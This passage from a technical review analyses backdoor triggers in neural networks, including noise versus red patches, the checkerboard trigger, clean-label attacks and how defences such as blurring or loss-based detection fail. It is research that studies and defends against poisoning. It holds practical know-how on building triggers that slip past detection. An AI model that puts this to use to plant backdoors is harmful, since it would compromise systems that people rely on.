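Kalra and colleagues attribute the red patch's lead to its strong contrast and its consistency. They drew the noise once and pasted the same nine pixels into every altered frame, so consistency from frame to frame can't explain the lead. The red patch is more uniform than the noise patch, with nine pixels of the same colour, and differs much more from its surroundings. The main experiment can't separate the effects of these two properties.

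The difference in contrast is large. In *car racing*, a modified copy of the game's source code, the road is grey, with a brightness of 102 in all three colour channels, and the grass is green, at (102, 204, 102). The noise has mean 127 and standard deviation 30. If b is the background colour and each channel has its own noise, the expected squared change per pixel is

Σ (127 − b_c)² + 3 · 30²

where the sum runs over the three channels c. This gives about 9,900 over grass and 4,600 over road. A pure red pixel, (255, 0, 0), gives about 75,400 and 44,200. The red patch therefore makes a squared change seven to ten times as large.

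Abad and colleagues' results show how much contrast can matter. On MNIST, black patches in the corners had low success rates because the background is already black, while white patches worked. Extreme brightness isn't always best, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, black and white corner patches mostly failed, while a large green patch of medium brightness reached a success rate of up to 40%.

Contrast with the usual content of that part of the image may matter more than brightness itself. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) defines a trigger's strength in a similar way:

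T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the change the trigger makes, and Σ describes how images of the same class vary. The formula gives a change more weight if ordinary images rarely vary in that direction. (The paper's verbal description reverses this.) A red square in a corner that usually shows grass or road could therefore be a stronger trigger than its raw contrast suggests.

A third patch in Kalra and colleagues' appendix helps to separate contrast from randomness. This colour-shift patch adds 40 brightness levels to every channel in the same 3-by-3 region, for a squared change of 4,800 per pixel. It is about as faint as the noise over road and fainter over grass, but it changes every pixel equally. These are the control rates with 5% of the gas frames altered, in an experiment where the rate with no patch was 22.33%:

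| | Faint | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Same change or colour in every pixel | Colour shift: 88.13% | Red: 97.86% |
| Random pixels | Gaussian noise: 85.07% | Not tested |

The faint uniform patch scored about 10 points below the red patch and only 3 points above the noise patch, which is also faint. Contrast therefore probably explains more of the noise patch's 13-point disadvantage than randomness does. The evidence is limited, because the uniform patch is a colour shift whose final colours depend on the background, while the red and noise patches look the same on any background.

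According to the main text, the colour shift was not a stronger attack than the red or noise patch, but in this table it does better than the noise patch. The difference is too small to show which is stronger, since the noise patch itself scored 80.35% in the main experiment and 85.07% here, apparently under the same settings. When Kalra and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, they found that the noise patch seemed to do better than the colour shift at low rates.

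The missing control is a random patch with as much contrast as the red one. Contrast would explain the gap if that patch also reached about 97%, and the random arrangement would explain it if the patch stayed near 85%. The test would need several random patterns, because nine random pixels can vary a lot between draws. Kalra and colleagues don't say whether their ten training runs shared one noise patch.

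Souri and colleagues tested high-contrast random patches, which performed about as well as their colourful patch, but the training images in that attack contained no patch. Some later attacks on robot policies change more than the images. For example, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaces five of 500 demonstrations with new ones, which also changes the recorded actions.

### Noise drawn once and noise drawn afresh

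Kalra and colleagues write that drawing new noise for each frame would make a backdoor much less likely, but they report no experiment on this. Fixed and fresh noise give a network different things to detect. Suppose the noise is added to an image x, and the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, a·x. If the noise is a fixed pattern t, the network can use t as its weights (a = t). The sum then rises by ‖t‖² on every altered image, so a single filter can detect the trigger.

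If the noise w is new for each image and has mean zero, a·w averages zero for every choice of weights a. The network must instead detect that neighbouring pixels differ more than usual, for instance by measuring the squared response, which rises by σ²‖a‖² on average. This requires a nonlinear step and enough pixels. An estimate of σ² from n independent noise values has a relative error of about √(2/n), which is 47% for nine pixels and 4% for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Natural texture makes detection harder. Fresh noise should therefore be a much better trigger over a whole image than in a tiny patch.

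But Kalra and colleagues paste their noise over the image with a mean of 127 rather than zero, so a redrawn patch would still be a greyish square in the same corner. The shift to this average colour accounts for about 73% of the patch's expected squared change over grass and about 41% over road. A policy could learn the grey square and ignore the speckle, so redrawing the noise might weaken the attack less than they expect.

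In *NoiseAttack*, Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024) used the standard deviation of the noise as the signal. They added white Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, to whole images. In their CIFAR-10 attack, they labelled airplanes with noise of standard deviation 5 as "bird" and airplanes with noise of standard deviation 10 as "cat". They also added noise to images of other classes but kept the correct labels, so the network had to recognise both the airplane and the noise level.

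On a ResNet50, this attack succeeded 93% of the time on average. Miah and colleagues chose the test-time noise levels that gave the best results, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. With a single target class, the attack's success rate was 97.19%, compared with 96.79% for a BadNets patch.

The errors suggest that the networks responded to the spread of the noise. With airplanes as the victim class and a poisoning rate of 10%, a VGG16 chose the other level's target 12% of the time when the noise levels were 5 and 7.5, but only 1.5% of the time when they were 5 and 12.5. When Miah and colleagues used four levels between 5 and 15 on a ResNet50, average success fell to 77%.

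*NoiseAttack* implies but doesn't state that each image gets new noise. If Miah and colleagues had scaled one fixed pattern up and down, a network could have recognised the pattern and estimated its strength. The false labels also pushed the networks harder to learn the noise than correct labels would have.

Research on protecting data from unauthorised training offers some evidence from correctly labelled images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) added random noise of up to 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 training image. When all images of a class shared one noise pattern, the network came to rely on the noise, and its accuracy on clean test images collapsed as training went on. When each image had its own noise, the network still learned the real content. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies in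 such experiments of about 10% with shared noise and 90% with separate noise for each image.

This result supports Kalra and colleagues' claim less strongly than it appears to, because the fresh noise was equally strong in every class and so gave no clue to the label. In a clean-label backdoor, only target-class images carry noise, so the presence of noise alone helps predict the label.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also created noise that differed from image to image but followed a rule specific to each class. They started from random values and computed each further pixel as a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours. A small filter can detect such a rule exactly, even though the pixels never repeat. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 11.75% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 93.62% after ordinary training, so a network can learn noise that never repeats, even under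 correct labels. However, white Gaussian noise has no rule linking neighbouring pixels, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues altered every training image rather than a small share of one class.

Patches may not need to be repeated exactly either. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) trains a robot's policy on many generated versions of a floor patch, on the grounds that a single fixed pattern is unreliable in the real world. However, this is a reinforcement-learning attack, and the versions can share shapes and colours, which independent noise samples do not.

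None of these studies adds fresh Gaussian noise to a small share of one correctly labelled class and then tests the network with new draws of that noise. Luo and colleagues' whole-image noise still worked after random rotations and resizing during training, which suggests such an attack could succeed. Testing both a small patch and whole-image noise would show whether the area of the noise matters as much as the calculation above predicts.

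## Eight patterns under identical conditions: the Checkerboard study

Kalra and colleagues' red and noise patches differed in both contrast and arrangement. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing arrangement alone. They compared eight patterns, each covering the whole of a CIFAR-10 photograph. For every pattern, they used a perturbation bound of 10/255 and altered only 20 images, or 0.4% of the target class. The attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with a checkerboard of single pixels and 0.64% with random noise. They derived the checkerboard from a formula, without training a surrogate model. The formula explains some of the results but not the overall ranking.

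### Which changes stand out

Suppose an attacker adds the same change v to every altered image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x for a clean image and w·x + w·v for an altered one. The two groups are easy to tell apart if w·v is large compared with the ordinary spread of w·x. Yang and colleagues measure this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which divides the squared distance between the two averages by the sum of the two variances:

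J(w) = (wᵀv)² / (2 wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the images, which records how much each pixel varies and how pixels vary together. Adding a constant leaves the variance unchanged, so both groups have the same variance, hence the 2. The weights that make J largest are proportional to Σ⁻¹v, and inserting them gives

J = ½ vᵀΣ⁻¹v

This is half the square of the trigger strength T in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, except that Σ now covers all the images instead of one class.

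For example, suppose photographs vary with a standard deviation of 50 in one direction and 2 in another. A change of 10 stands out far more in the second direction, where J = 12.5, than in the first, where J = 0.02.

Yang and colleagues use a linear classifier because the first layer of a vision network is also linear, so a trigger that is easy to separate there should be easy to learn. The formula tends to favour colour patterns, because photographs vary less in colour contrasts than in brightness, but they consider only patterns that change all three colour channels equally. They argue that the early filters of trained networks respond mainly to edges in brightness.

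### From smooth photographs to alternating pixels

Even for brightness alone, the covariance matrix of a 32-by-32 image has about a million entries, and an attacker would need the training data to estimate them. Yang and colleagues replace it with an assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. In their model, the inverse covariance is proportional to a matrix that adds up the squared differences between neighbours, so the score of a brightness pattern g becomes

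J ∝ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically. A uniform brightening scores zero, because it leaves every difference between neighbours unchanged.

If each value of g must lie between −1 and 1, a pair can contribute at most 4, when one pixel is at +1 and the other at −1. On a chessboard, every neighbour of a white square is black, so all pairs can reach 4 at once. The best pattern is therefore

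g(i, j) = (−1)^(i+j)

At a bound of 10/255, this raises every other pixel by 10 brightness levels and lowers the rest by 10.

### The eight patterns

The table gives results for a ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs, with each pattern at the same strength in training and testing. "Neighbour score" is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, calculated here from the shape of each pattern. "Energy" is the summed squared change relative to the checkerboard.

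| Pattern | Neighbour score | Energy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.64% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | about 2 | 1 | 4.15% |
| Colour pattern from measured image statistics | – | – | 10.23% |
| Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels | 1.94 | 1 | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 2 | 1 | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 2 | 1 | 84.01% |
| Brightness pattern from measured image statistics | – | – | 93.48% |
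| Checkerboard | 4 | 1 | 95.72% |

The random noise had no visible effect, since a clean network's ordinary errors would already give a success rate of about 0.65% if they were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

But the noise was also weaker than the checkerboard. Values spread evenly between −10 and 10 change pixels by a root-mean-square of 5.8 levels, compared with 10 for a pattern that changes every pixel by the full amount. In tests by Yu and colleagues, noise had almost no effect even at 16/255 with 500 altered images, so noise at 10/255 on 20 images was unlikely to work.

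Salt-and-pepper noise is a fairer comparison because it has the same bound and energy as the checkerboard and differs only in arrangement. It moves each pixel up or down at random by the full amount allowed. Its success rate was 92 percentage points lower than the checkerboard's. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that arrangement alone can determine whether a network learns a trigger.

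### Does the formula predict the ranking?

The formula correctly identifies the most effective pattern but ranks the others poorly. Salt-and-pepper noise, 2-by-2 blocks and both kinds of stripes all have a neighbour score of about 2, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. Horizontal and vertical stripes have exactly the same score, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points.

The smoothness assumption could be at fault. Yang and colleagues base it on the observation that photographs vary less at finer scales. In a simple version of that rule, variance falls with the square of the spatial frequency (the number of cycles per pixel). Applying the rule directly, with the checkerboard again set to 4, gives 2 for stripes, 1.33 for salt-and-pepper noise and 1 for the blocks. That correctly puts stripes ahead of blocks, but it still ranks salt-and-pepper noise above the blocks,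 even though the blocks succeeded eight times as often.

The colour pattern is also a problem for the exact formula. Every brightness pattern is also a permissible colour pattern, so if both measured patterns maximise the formula within their own type, the colour pattern must score at least as high as the brightness pattern. Yet it succeeded on 10% of images, compared with 93% for the brightness pattern. Yang and colleagues expected colour to do worse, but their reason concerns the filters that networks learn, which the formula does not include.

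Still, the formula is a reasonable guide among regular patterns. Barni and colleagues' sine wave is a coarser set of vertical stripes. If Yang and colleagues used the usual six cycles per image, its neighbour score is 0.31. With 20 altered images and a bound of 10/255, the wave succeeded 0.36% of the time and stripes one pixel wide succeeded 84.01% of the time. The formula correctly predicts that the finer stripes do better, but fineness may not explain the whole gap because the wave has half the stripes' energy.

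### Repeating patterns survive small shifts

Data augmentation might explain why the random patterns did so badly. Yang and colleagues applied "standard training-time spatial augmentation" after adding the trigger, but they don't specify whether they used crops, shifts or flips. The usual procedure for CIFAR-10 shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors half of the images, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions of each image.

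Moving a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, and moving it by two restores it. Mirroring a 32-pixel-wide checkerboard also swaps the light and dark squares. Apart from the edges, the network therefore receives only two versions of the trigger, one the negative of the other. The same holds for stripes. The pattern of 2-by-2 blocks repeats every four pixels and has eight versions.

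A random pattern never repeats, so all 162 versions look different. Twenty images over 100 passes through the data give 2,000 presentations, so each version appears only about 12 times in training, including the unshifted one that the test images carry.

These counts match the results better than the neighbour scores do:

- patterns with two versions succeeded on 58–96% of images;
- the pattern with eight versions succeeded on 34%;
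- patterns with 162 versions succeeded on 4% or less.

Random patterns can still work with augmentation. Luo and colleagues' noise worked better with augmentation than without it, though their noise was much stronger and was added to far more images.

Augmentation may not be the cause either. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so one filter can respond to a checkerboard at about a thousand positions, even when the image isn't shifted. A filter that fits one part of a random pattern fits no other part. Training the same networks without augmentation would help tell the two explanations apart. If salt-and-pepper noise then came close to the checkerboard, the shifts would be responsible.

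### How much did the altered images add?

Yang and colleagues also tested the checkerboard on an unpoisoned network, which assigned 5.20% of triggered images to the target class. The 20 altered images therefore account for about 90 percentage points of the checkerboard's success rate. They ran this control only for the checkerboard. The 4.15% rate for salt-and-pepper noise is lower than the checkerboard's rate without poisoning, so the network may not have learned the noise trigger at all.

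The checkerboard also worked with a weaker training trigger or fewer poisoned images when the test trigger was stronger. Altering twenty training images by 4/255 gave 95.92% success at a test strength of 10/255. Altering a single image, one in 50,000, gave 99.15% when the training strength was 10/255 and the test strength 20/255. The 5.20% figure for an unpoisoned network may be higher with a trigger of twice the strength, so the single-image result needs a control at 20/255.

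All these results are for one target class, class 0 ("airplane" in CIFAR-10). Other classes may be easier or harder to attack, and a fine pattern may shift a model's predictions towards some classes more than others even without poisoning.

### Other attacks with the same few images

Yang and colleagues also ran nine existing clean-label attacks, using the original code or the published descriptions. They altered 20 images in CIFAR-10, 50 in CIFAR-100, 20 in CelebA and 600 in their 100-class ImageNet subset. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so 50 images make up 10% of the target class, while the 600 ImageNet images make up about 46% of the target class in that subset.

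The training limit, where one applied, was 10/255. In the table, the number before each arrow is the success rate (%) at the training strength, and the number after it is the rate with the trigger doubled at test time. The ImageNet column comes from the first version of the paper.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 7.17 → 9.18 | 0.10 → 0.10 |
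| Patch on perturbed images | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 6.11 → 8.11 | 0.14 → 0.14 |
| Sleeper Agent | 0.70 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.04 | 36.10 → 45.68 | 0 → 0 |
| Invisible Poison | 0.60 → 0.65 | 9.03 → 44.66 | 29.06 → 48.84 | 0.10 → 0.63 |
| Yu and colleagues' attack | 10.18 → 13.52 | 8.04 → 11.33 | 47.82 → 58.16 | 1.26 → 2.88 |
| Hybrid | 7.04 → 9.87 | 0.20 → 0.55 | 42.09 → 94.94 | 0.14 → 0.42 |
| Narcissus | 0.53 → 2.14 | 11.42 → 33.55 | 8.29 → 10.06 | 8.72 → 24.91 |
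| COMBAT | 6.08 → 48.73 | 4.77 → 23.72 | 36.45 → 87.12 | 32.75 → 64.51 |
| Attribute trigger | 34.99 | 83.3 | 37.01 | 93.4 |
| Checkerboard | 95.72 → 99.99 | 96.39 → 99.84 | 100 → 100 | 57.33 → 94.17 |

Invisible Poison and Hybrid both use optimisation. The attribute trigger, from *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, uses a generative model to change visible features of the picture, so no pixel limit applies and the other rows aren't comparable with it. Sleeper Agent's figures cover images from a single source class.

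On the three datasets of smaller images, the checkerboard beat every learned trigger by a wide margin, so an attacker doesn't need optimisation to get a trigger with high learnability. This result doesn't mean that the learned triggers are poor in general, because Yang and colleagues ran most of them far outside the conditions they were designed for.

The result for *Narcissus* is the most surprising. *Narcissus* reported 97% with 25 altered CIFAR-10 images, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.53% with 20. The original trigger was 1.6 times as strong in training and 4.8 times as strong in testing, which may have put it above a threshold like those Lin and colleagues found for other patterns. Yang and colleagues also used a different surrogate, a ResNet-18 matching the victim, which they say favours attacks that need one. Nobody has run the two configurations side by side, so an error in the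 reimplementation remains possible.

*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues) shows the effect of the number of images more clearly. It reported an attack success rate of 97.73% on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 10/255, but altered 2,500 images, or 5% of the dataset. With only 20 images, the rate fell to 6.08%. Doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 48.73%, so the network had learned something from those 20 images.

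The low scores of the older attacks are easier to trust because Huynh and colleagues found much the same. When they altered 0.05% of CIFAR-10 (25 images), the sine wave at a strength of 25/255 succeeded 0.27% of the time, and the patch on perturbed images succeeded 0.79% of the time. When they altered 5% of the dataset, the same two attacks reached 69.35% and 65.69%.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues list success rates for five of the attacks under published settings: 23% for the patch on perturbed images, 73% for Invisible Poison, 50% for Narcissus, 61% for Sleeper Agent and 93% for Yu and colleagues' attack. These match the rates Yu and colleagues measured with 500 altered images and a common limit of 16/255 in training and testing, which was stricter than some of the attacks were designed for. When Yu and colleagues ran each attack in its original setting, the rates were 96%, 98%, 92%,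 71% and 93%, respectively. The success rate of Narcissus on the same dataset is therefore 0.5%, 50% or 92%, depending on the conditions.

### Textured photographs

The checkerboard's success rate on ImageNet was 0.08% when Yang and colleagues randomly chose the 600 training images to alter. It reached 57.33% only when they chose the smoothest images in the target class. They explain that the fine texture of larger photographs hides the pattern. The 0.08% is also a rough control, because an unpoisoned network would probably not respond more strongly than this one did. The altered images must therefore account for nearly all of the 57.33%.

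COMBAT reached 32.75%, but its images may have been chosen at random, since Yang and colleagues describe the selection as part of their own attack. If so, COMBAT did far better than the checkerboard under equal conditions, and the checkerboard's lead on ImageNet came from the selection. In a later version of the paper, with 520 images and a limit of 16/255, COMBAT reached 57.68%.

Huynh and colleagues remove the finest detail from COMBAT's triggers to make them harder to detect. Those triggers should therefore score poorly on Yang and colleagues' formula, yet among triggers with a pixel limit, only the checkerboard worked better on ImageNet. Fine alternation is evidently not the only way to make a trigger easy to learn.

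The selection might also work because the smoothest photographs of a class are unusual for that class. Nguyen and colleagues raised success by choosing images unlike the rest of their class. Choosing smooth but typical images would show whether texture itself matters. The CIFAR-10 results can't settle this, because the checkerboard succeeded on about 95% of images with or without selection.

### Transformers

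Yang and colleagues tested six kinds of network on CIFAR-10. They altered 20 images for the four convolutional networks and 100 for the two transformers, which divide an image into small tiles and relate them to each other.

| Network | Altered images | Clean accuracy | Success | Success at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 95.53% | 98.83% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 94.55% | 95.72% | 99.99% |
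| VGG16 | 20 | 93.06% | 92.13% | 99.94% |
| MobileNetV3 | 20 | 92.67% | 89.09% | 98.76% |
| CCT (transformer) | 100 | 88.38% | 76.06% | 99.89% |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | 100 | 83.72% | 53.58% | 94.58% |

The attack succeeds more often on networks with higher clean accuracy, without exception, even though the transformers had five times as many altered images. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models learn the backdoor more readily. But the two least accurate networks are also the two transformers, so network design could matter just as much. The formula doesn't predict a difference between the designs, since a transformer's first step is also linear and could pick out a checkerboard directly. Training a transformer to 94% accuracy, for instance by starting from pretrained weights, would help separate the effect of accuracy from that of design.

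### Blur removes the checkerboard

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. In a checkerboard, neighbouring changes have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. If a 3-by-3 blur uses the weights a, b, a in each direction, with 2a + b = 1, it leaves (b − 2a)² of the checkerboard's strength. The table sets this share, calculated for each filter, beside Yang and colleagues' success rates at a test strength of 10/255:

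| Filter | Checkerboard left | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 95.97% |
| Plain average, 3 by 3 | 11% | 65.07% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 8% | 0.85% |
| Plain average, 5 by 5 | 4% | 1.18% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 1% | 0.67% |

The attack worked only when the filter left more than about one brightness level of the original ten. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% under the Gaussian blur with σ = 1. JPEG compression at quality 85, which is common for ordinary photographs, also reduced success to 0.64%, with clean accuracy at 92.41%. Coarser checkerboards resisted filtering better but needed more altered images.

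These results reveal another weakness in the formula. The high clean accuracy suggests that the networks were also trained on filtered images. In that case the filter, written as a matrix B, turns v into Bv and Σ into BΣBᵀ. If B is invertible, it cancels out of vᵀΣ⁻¹v and the score stays the same, because the filter weakens the trigger and the photographs' own fine detail by the same factor. An ideal linear classifier could compensate with larger weights. The ResNet-18 evidently didn't, so in a real network the trigger's absolute size matters as well as its size relative to natural variation. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels may also have removed what remained of the trigger after the strongest filters.

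Yang and colleagues tested a defence that measured how much checkerboard each image contained and subtracted exactly that amount. For an image x with trigger strength α, the measured amount is the image's own share plus α, so the subtraction should remove the trigger completely, except where pixels had already reached pure black or white. But the attack succeeded on 50.04% of images, and on 99.78% at triple strength. Either many CIFAR-10 images contain enough black or white pixels to preserve part of the pattern, or the test didn't follow the printed formula.

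### The altered images were not learned first

Some defences look for altered images among those the network learns fastest. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss for nine attacks and found that it fell much faster on altered images than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. It fell faster for stronger attacks. In six attacks, the loss on altered images was almost zero after two passes, and the sine wave was among the three slower ones.

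The checkerboard was an exception. Yang and colleagues found that, early in training, the loss on images altered with it was about as high as on clean images, or higher. The defence therefore set aside the wrong images, and the attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time, while clean accuracy fell from 94.24% to 91.37%. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, also found cases in which the loss on images with a BadNets patch was no lower than on clean ones.

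The small number of altered images could explain the result. With 20 among 50,000 and batches of 256, only about one training step in ten includes an altered image, so the network has little early exposure to the trigger. The checkerboard may also make the images harder to recognise at first. It raised an unpoisoned network's errors towards the target class from roughly 0.65% to 5.20%, so it interferes with the natural features. An airplane with a checkerboard could then have a higher loss than a clean airplane until the network learns the trigger. Turner and colleagues deliberately used perturbations to raise the loss in a similar way.

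The loss on altered images is an indirect sign of when a network learns a trigger, because the network can also classify an airplane correctly from its shape. The attack success rate after each pass is a more direct measure. Yu and colleagues measured it for their own attack, with 500 altered images, and found it fairly high from the beginning. Measuring it for the checkerboard, with 20 images and with 500, would show whether the number of images or the pattern delays the learning.

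The altered images didn't stand out in the trained network's internal representations either. Spectral Signatures, the defence that caught 28 of Zhao and colleagues' 30 altered videos, found none of the 20 checkerboard images, although it wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about three. A trigger can therefore be easy for a network to learn without separating its training images from the rest of their class. Zhao and colleagues altered 30% of their target class, compared with 0.4% here, which may be why their videos formed a distinct group.

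## Explanations for why some triggers are learned and others are not

Yang and colleagues' formula picked out the best of their eight patterns but ranked the rest poorly, and no other single explanation fits all the experiments either. Five explanations make different predictions for the three kinds of trigger:

| Explanation | Noise trigger | Fixed patch | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition with the class's own features | Works if strong enough to outweigh the photograph | Works if the images under it are hard to classify | Works if it disrupts or outweighs the photograph |
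| Head start in a clean model | None | Usually none | Large |
| Size and contrast | Hard when faint | Easy when large and bright | No advantage at equal strength |
| Separability and frequency | Easy, because it is full of fine detail | Fairly easy, because of its sharp edges | Depends on the pattern |
| Regular patterns survive shifts and suit convolution filters | Hard, because it never repeats | Easy unless a crop removes it | Depends on whether it repeats |

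The last row is an inference from the checkerboard results. None of the experiments described so far tests it directly.

### Competition with the class's own features

Turner and colleagues found that a network that already recognises birds learns little about a trigger from pictures labelled "bird", because it can classify them without it. The content of the photograph can also stop the trigger from working at test time, since a picture of a car still looks like a car after the trigger is added.

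Yu and colleagues separated these two obstacles by showing poisoned networks the trigger without a photograph. One corner of their trigger holds a pattern optimised to be easy to tell apart from clean images, and the rest is an adversarial perturbation computed for each image. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the networks chose the target class at these rates, in per cent:

| Network | Altered images | Trigger on a photograph | Trigger on black | Trigger on mid-grey |
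|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 300 | 14 | 80 | 93 |
| ResNet18 | 500 | 33 | 92 | 98 |
| ResNet18 | 1,000 | 47 | 98 | 98 |
| VGG16 | 300 | 13 | 84 | 94 |
| VGG16 | 500 | 48 | 95 | 98 |
| VGG16 | 1,000 | 51 | 98 | 99 |

About 10 percentage points of the attack's success rate on photographs come from pictures that already belong to the target class. With 300 altered images, the attack therefore almost failed on photographs, yet both networks recognised the trigger on its own at least 80% of the time. They had apparently learned the trigger, but the photographs' own features outweighed it.

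Yu and colleagues don't report the same test on an unpoisoned network. Such a network might also classify a faint pattern on plain grey as "airplane", the target class, because it resembles sky. But on ResNet18 the rate on plain black rose from 80% to 98% as the number of altered images grew, so poisoning must account for part of the result.

### Three conditions for a successful trigger

Yu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how often a clean-label attack fails. Let F be the network trained on the poisoned data, G a network trained on clean data, t the target class and P(x) the trigger for image x. Write D for the difference F_t − G_t, which is how much more probability F gives to the target class than G does. The trigger has to meet three conditions:

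1. On target-class images, the trigger makes G doubt the correct class: the average of G_t(x + P(x)) is at most ε.
2. Triggers look alike across classes: for any set A of patterns, Pr(P(x) ∈ A | y ≠ t) ≤ λ · Pr(P(x) ∈ A | y = t), with λ ≥ 1.
3. The trigger has about the same effect with or without a photograph: the average of |D(P(x)) − D(x + P(x))| is at most τ.

Then, with high probability,

failure rate ≤ λ · O( (R + C)/r + s )

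Here r is the share of the target class altered, R is the average training loss on the poisoned data, and C measures how flexible the network is. The term s shrinks as the training set grows, as ε and τ approach 0, and as λ approaches 1.

The proof starts from a low training loss, which means F classifies the altered images with high confidence. Since G does not (condition 1), the confidence must come from the poisoning. Condition 3 implies that this confidence depends on the trigger and not on the photograph underneath. Other classes' images carry similar triggers (condition 2), so the trigger works on them too.

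The O leaves out a constant, so the limit can't be used to predict an actual success rate. The limit is also loose when few images are altered. The checkerboard experiments altered 0.4% of the class, so dividing by r multiplies the loss and flexibility terms by 250. The conditions are also not necessary. *Narcissus* deliberately violates the first one by using a trigger that makes birds look more like birds.

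The conditions are more useful for comparing triggers. Any pattern reused unchanged, whether noise or a patch, fully meets the second condition. Faint noise and small patches tend to fail the first because they leave the photograph easy to recognise.

To test the theory, Yu and colleagues measured two losses for each kind of trigger. The first is a clean network's loss on triggered images, which should be high. The second is the loss of a small two-layer network trained to tell triggered images from clean ones, which should be low. Guessing would give a second loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The table shows results for ResNet18 with 500 altered images, first at 16/255 and then at 32/255. For the scattered pixels, the two results are for 200 and then 300 pixels set to black.

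| Trigger | Clean network's loss | Loss in telling triggered from clean | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.40 → 6.28 | 0.014 → 0.0001 | 12% → 99% |
| Scattered black pixels | 3.87 → 6.33 | 0.004 → 0.003 | 59% → 94% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 2.92 → 15.45 | 0.002 → 0.0001 | 51% → 92% |
| Adversarial perturbation for each image | 8.92 → 16.38 | 1.27 → 0.35 | 22% → 80% |
| Pattern optimised to be easy to tell apart | 1.19 → 4.22 | 0.0001 → 0.00001 | 30% → 93% |
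| Yu and colleagues' combination | 6.53 → 14.65 | 0.001 → 0.0001 | 93% → 99% |

At 16/255, the perturbations made for each image disrupted the clean network badly, but the small network could barely detect them, and the attack reached 22%. The easily detected pattern disrupted the clean network least, and its attack reached 30%. Combining the two gave 93%. This is good evidence that a trigger must be both easy to detect and able to compete with the photograph.

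The results at 32/255 are less informative, because doubling the strength improved both measures for every trigger. The clean network's loss is also an imperfect test of condition 1, because it is calculated on images of all classes and the condition concerns only the target class.

The noise in this experiment moved each pixel up or down by the full amount allowed, so it was not Gaussian. Gaussian noise clipped to the same limit would have less energy and might need a higher limit to work.

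### How strength trades against the number of images

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* derives how much stronger a trigger must be when fewer training examples carry it. The model has two classes of points, each a Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ, centred at μ for the source class and −μ for the target class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, shifts each point by αv, and relabels it as the target class, so this is a dirty-label attack. The classifier is a single neuron trained with squared error:

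f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The classifier predicts the source class when the score is positive and the target class when it is negative. Without feature learning, β is zero and the classifier is linear. With it, u points in the direction that best detects the trigger, and training sets β.

In the linear case, the altered points tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies α further along that direction, so its score changes in proportion to πα². To keep the same success rate with fewer altered points, the attacker must hold πα² constant:

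α ∝ π^(−1/2)

With feature learning, β grows in proportion to πα², and the squared term multiplies it by another α². The attacker must therefore hold πα⁴ constant:

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If an attacker alters one hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the linear case, but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. Doubling the trigger's strength has the same effect as altering 4 times as many examples in the linear case and 16 times as many with feature learning.

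Yu and colleagues' clean-label results also support this. With 500 altered images and a perturbation bound of 8/255, their attack on ResNet18 succeeded 33% of the time. Doubling the number of images raised this to 47%, while doubling the bound raised it to 93%. Trigger strength clearly mattered more than the number of images, although these figures don't show which of the two laws holds.

The required strength also depends on the trigger's direction. It is proportional to 1/T, where

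T² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

If the data have variance L along the trigger's direction, then T = 1/√L, and the required strength grows with √L. The paper describes high-variance directions as requiring less strength, which contradicts this formula. Its experiments used the direction of greatest variance, which requires the most strength according to the formula, but this doesn't affect the two exponents.

The researchers fitted the model to pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. However, they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions matched to the images, so they did not test the model on real images. In a separate comparison, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were frozen.

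### The same model with correct labels

The published analysis covers only false labels, but the same equations show why correct labels make an attack harder. Let S be the distance from a class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, divided by the spread within a class. At S = 1.5, a clean classifier is right 93% of the time. Its average score is S²/(1 + S²) = 0.69 for the source class and −0.69 for the target class, while the labels are +1 and −1.

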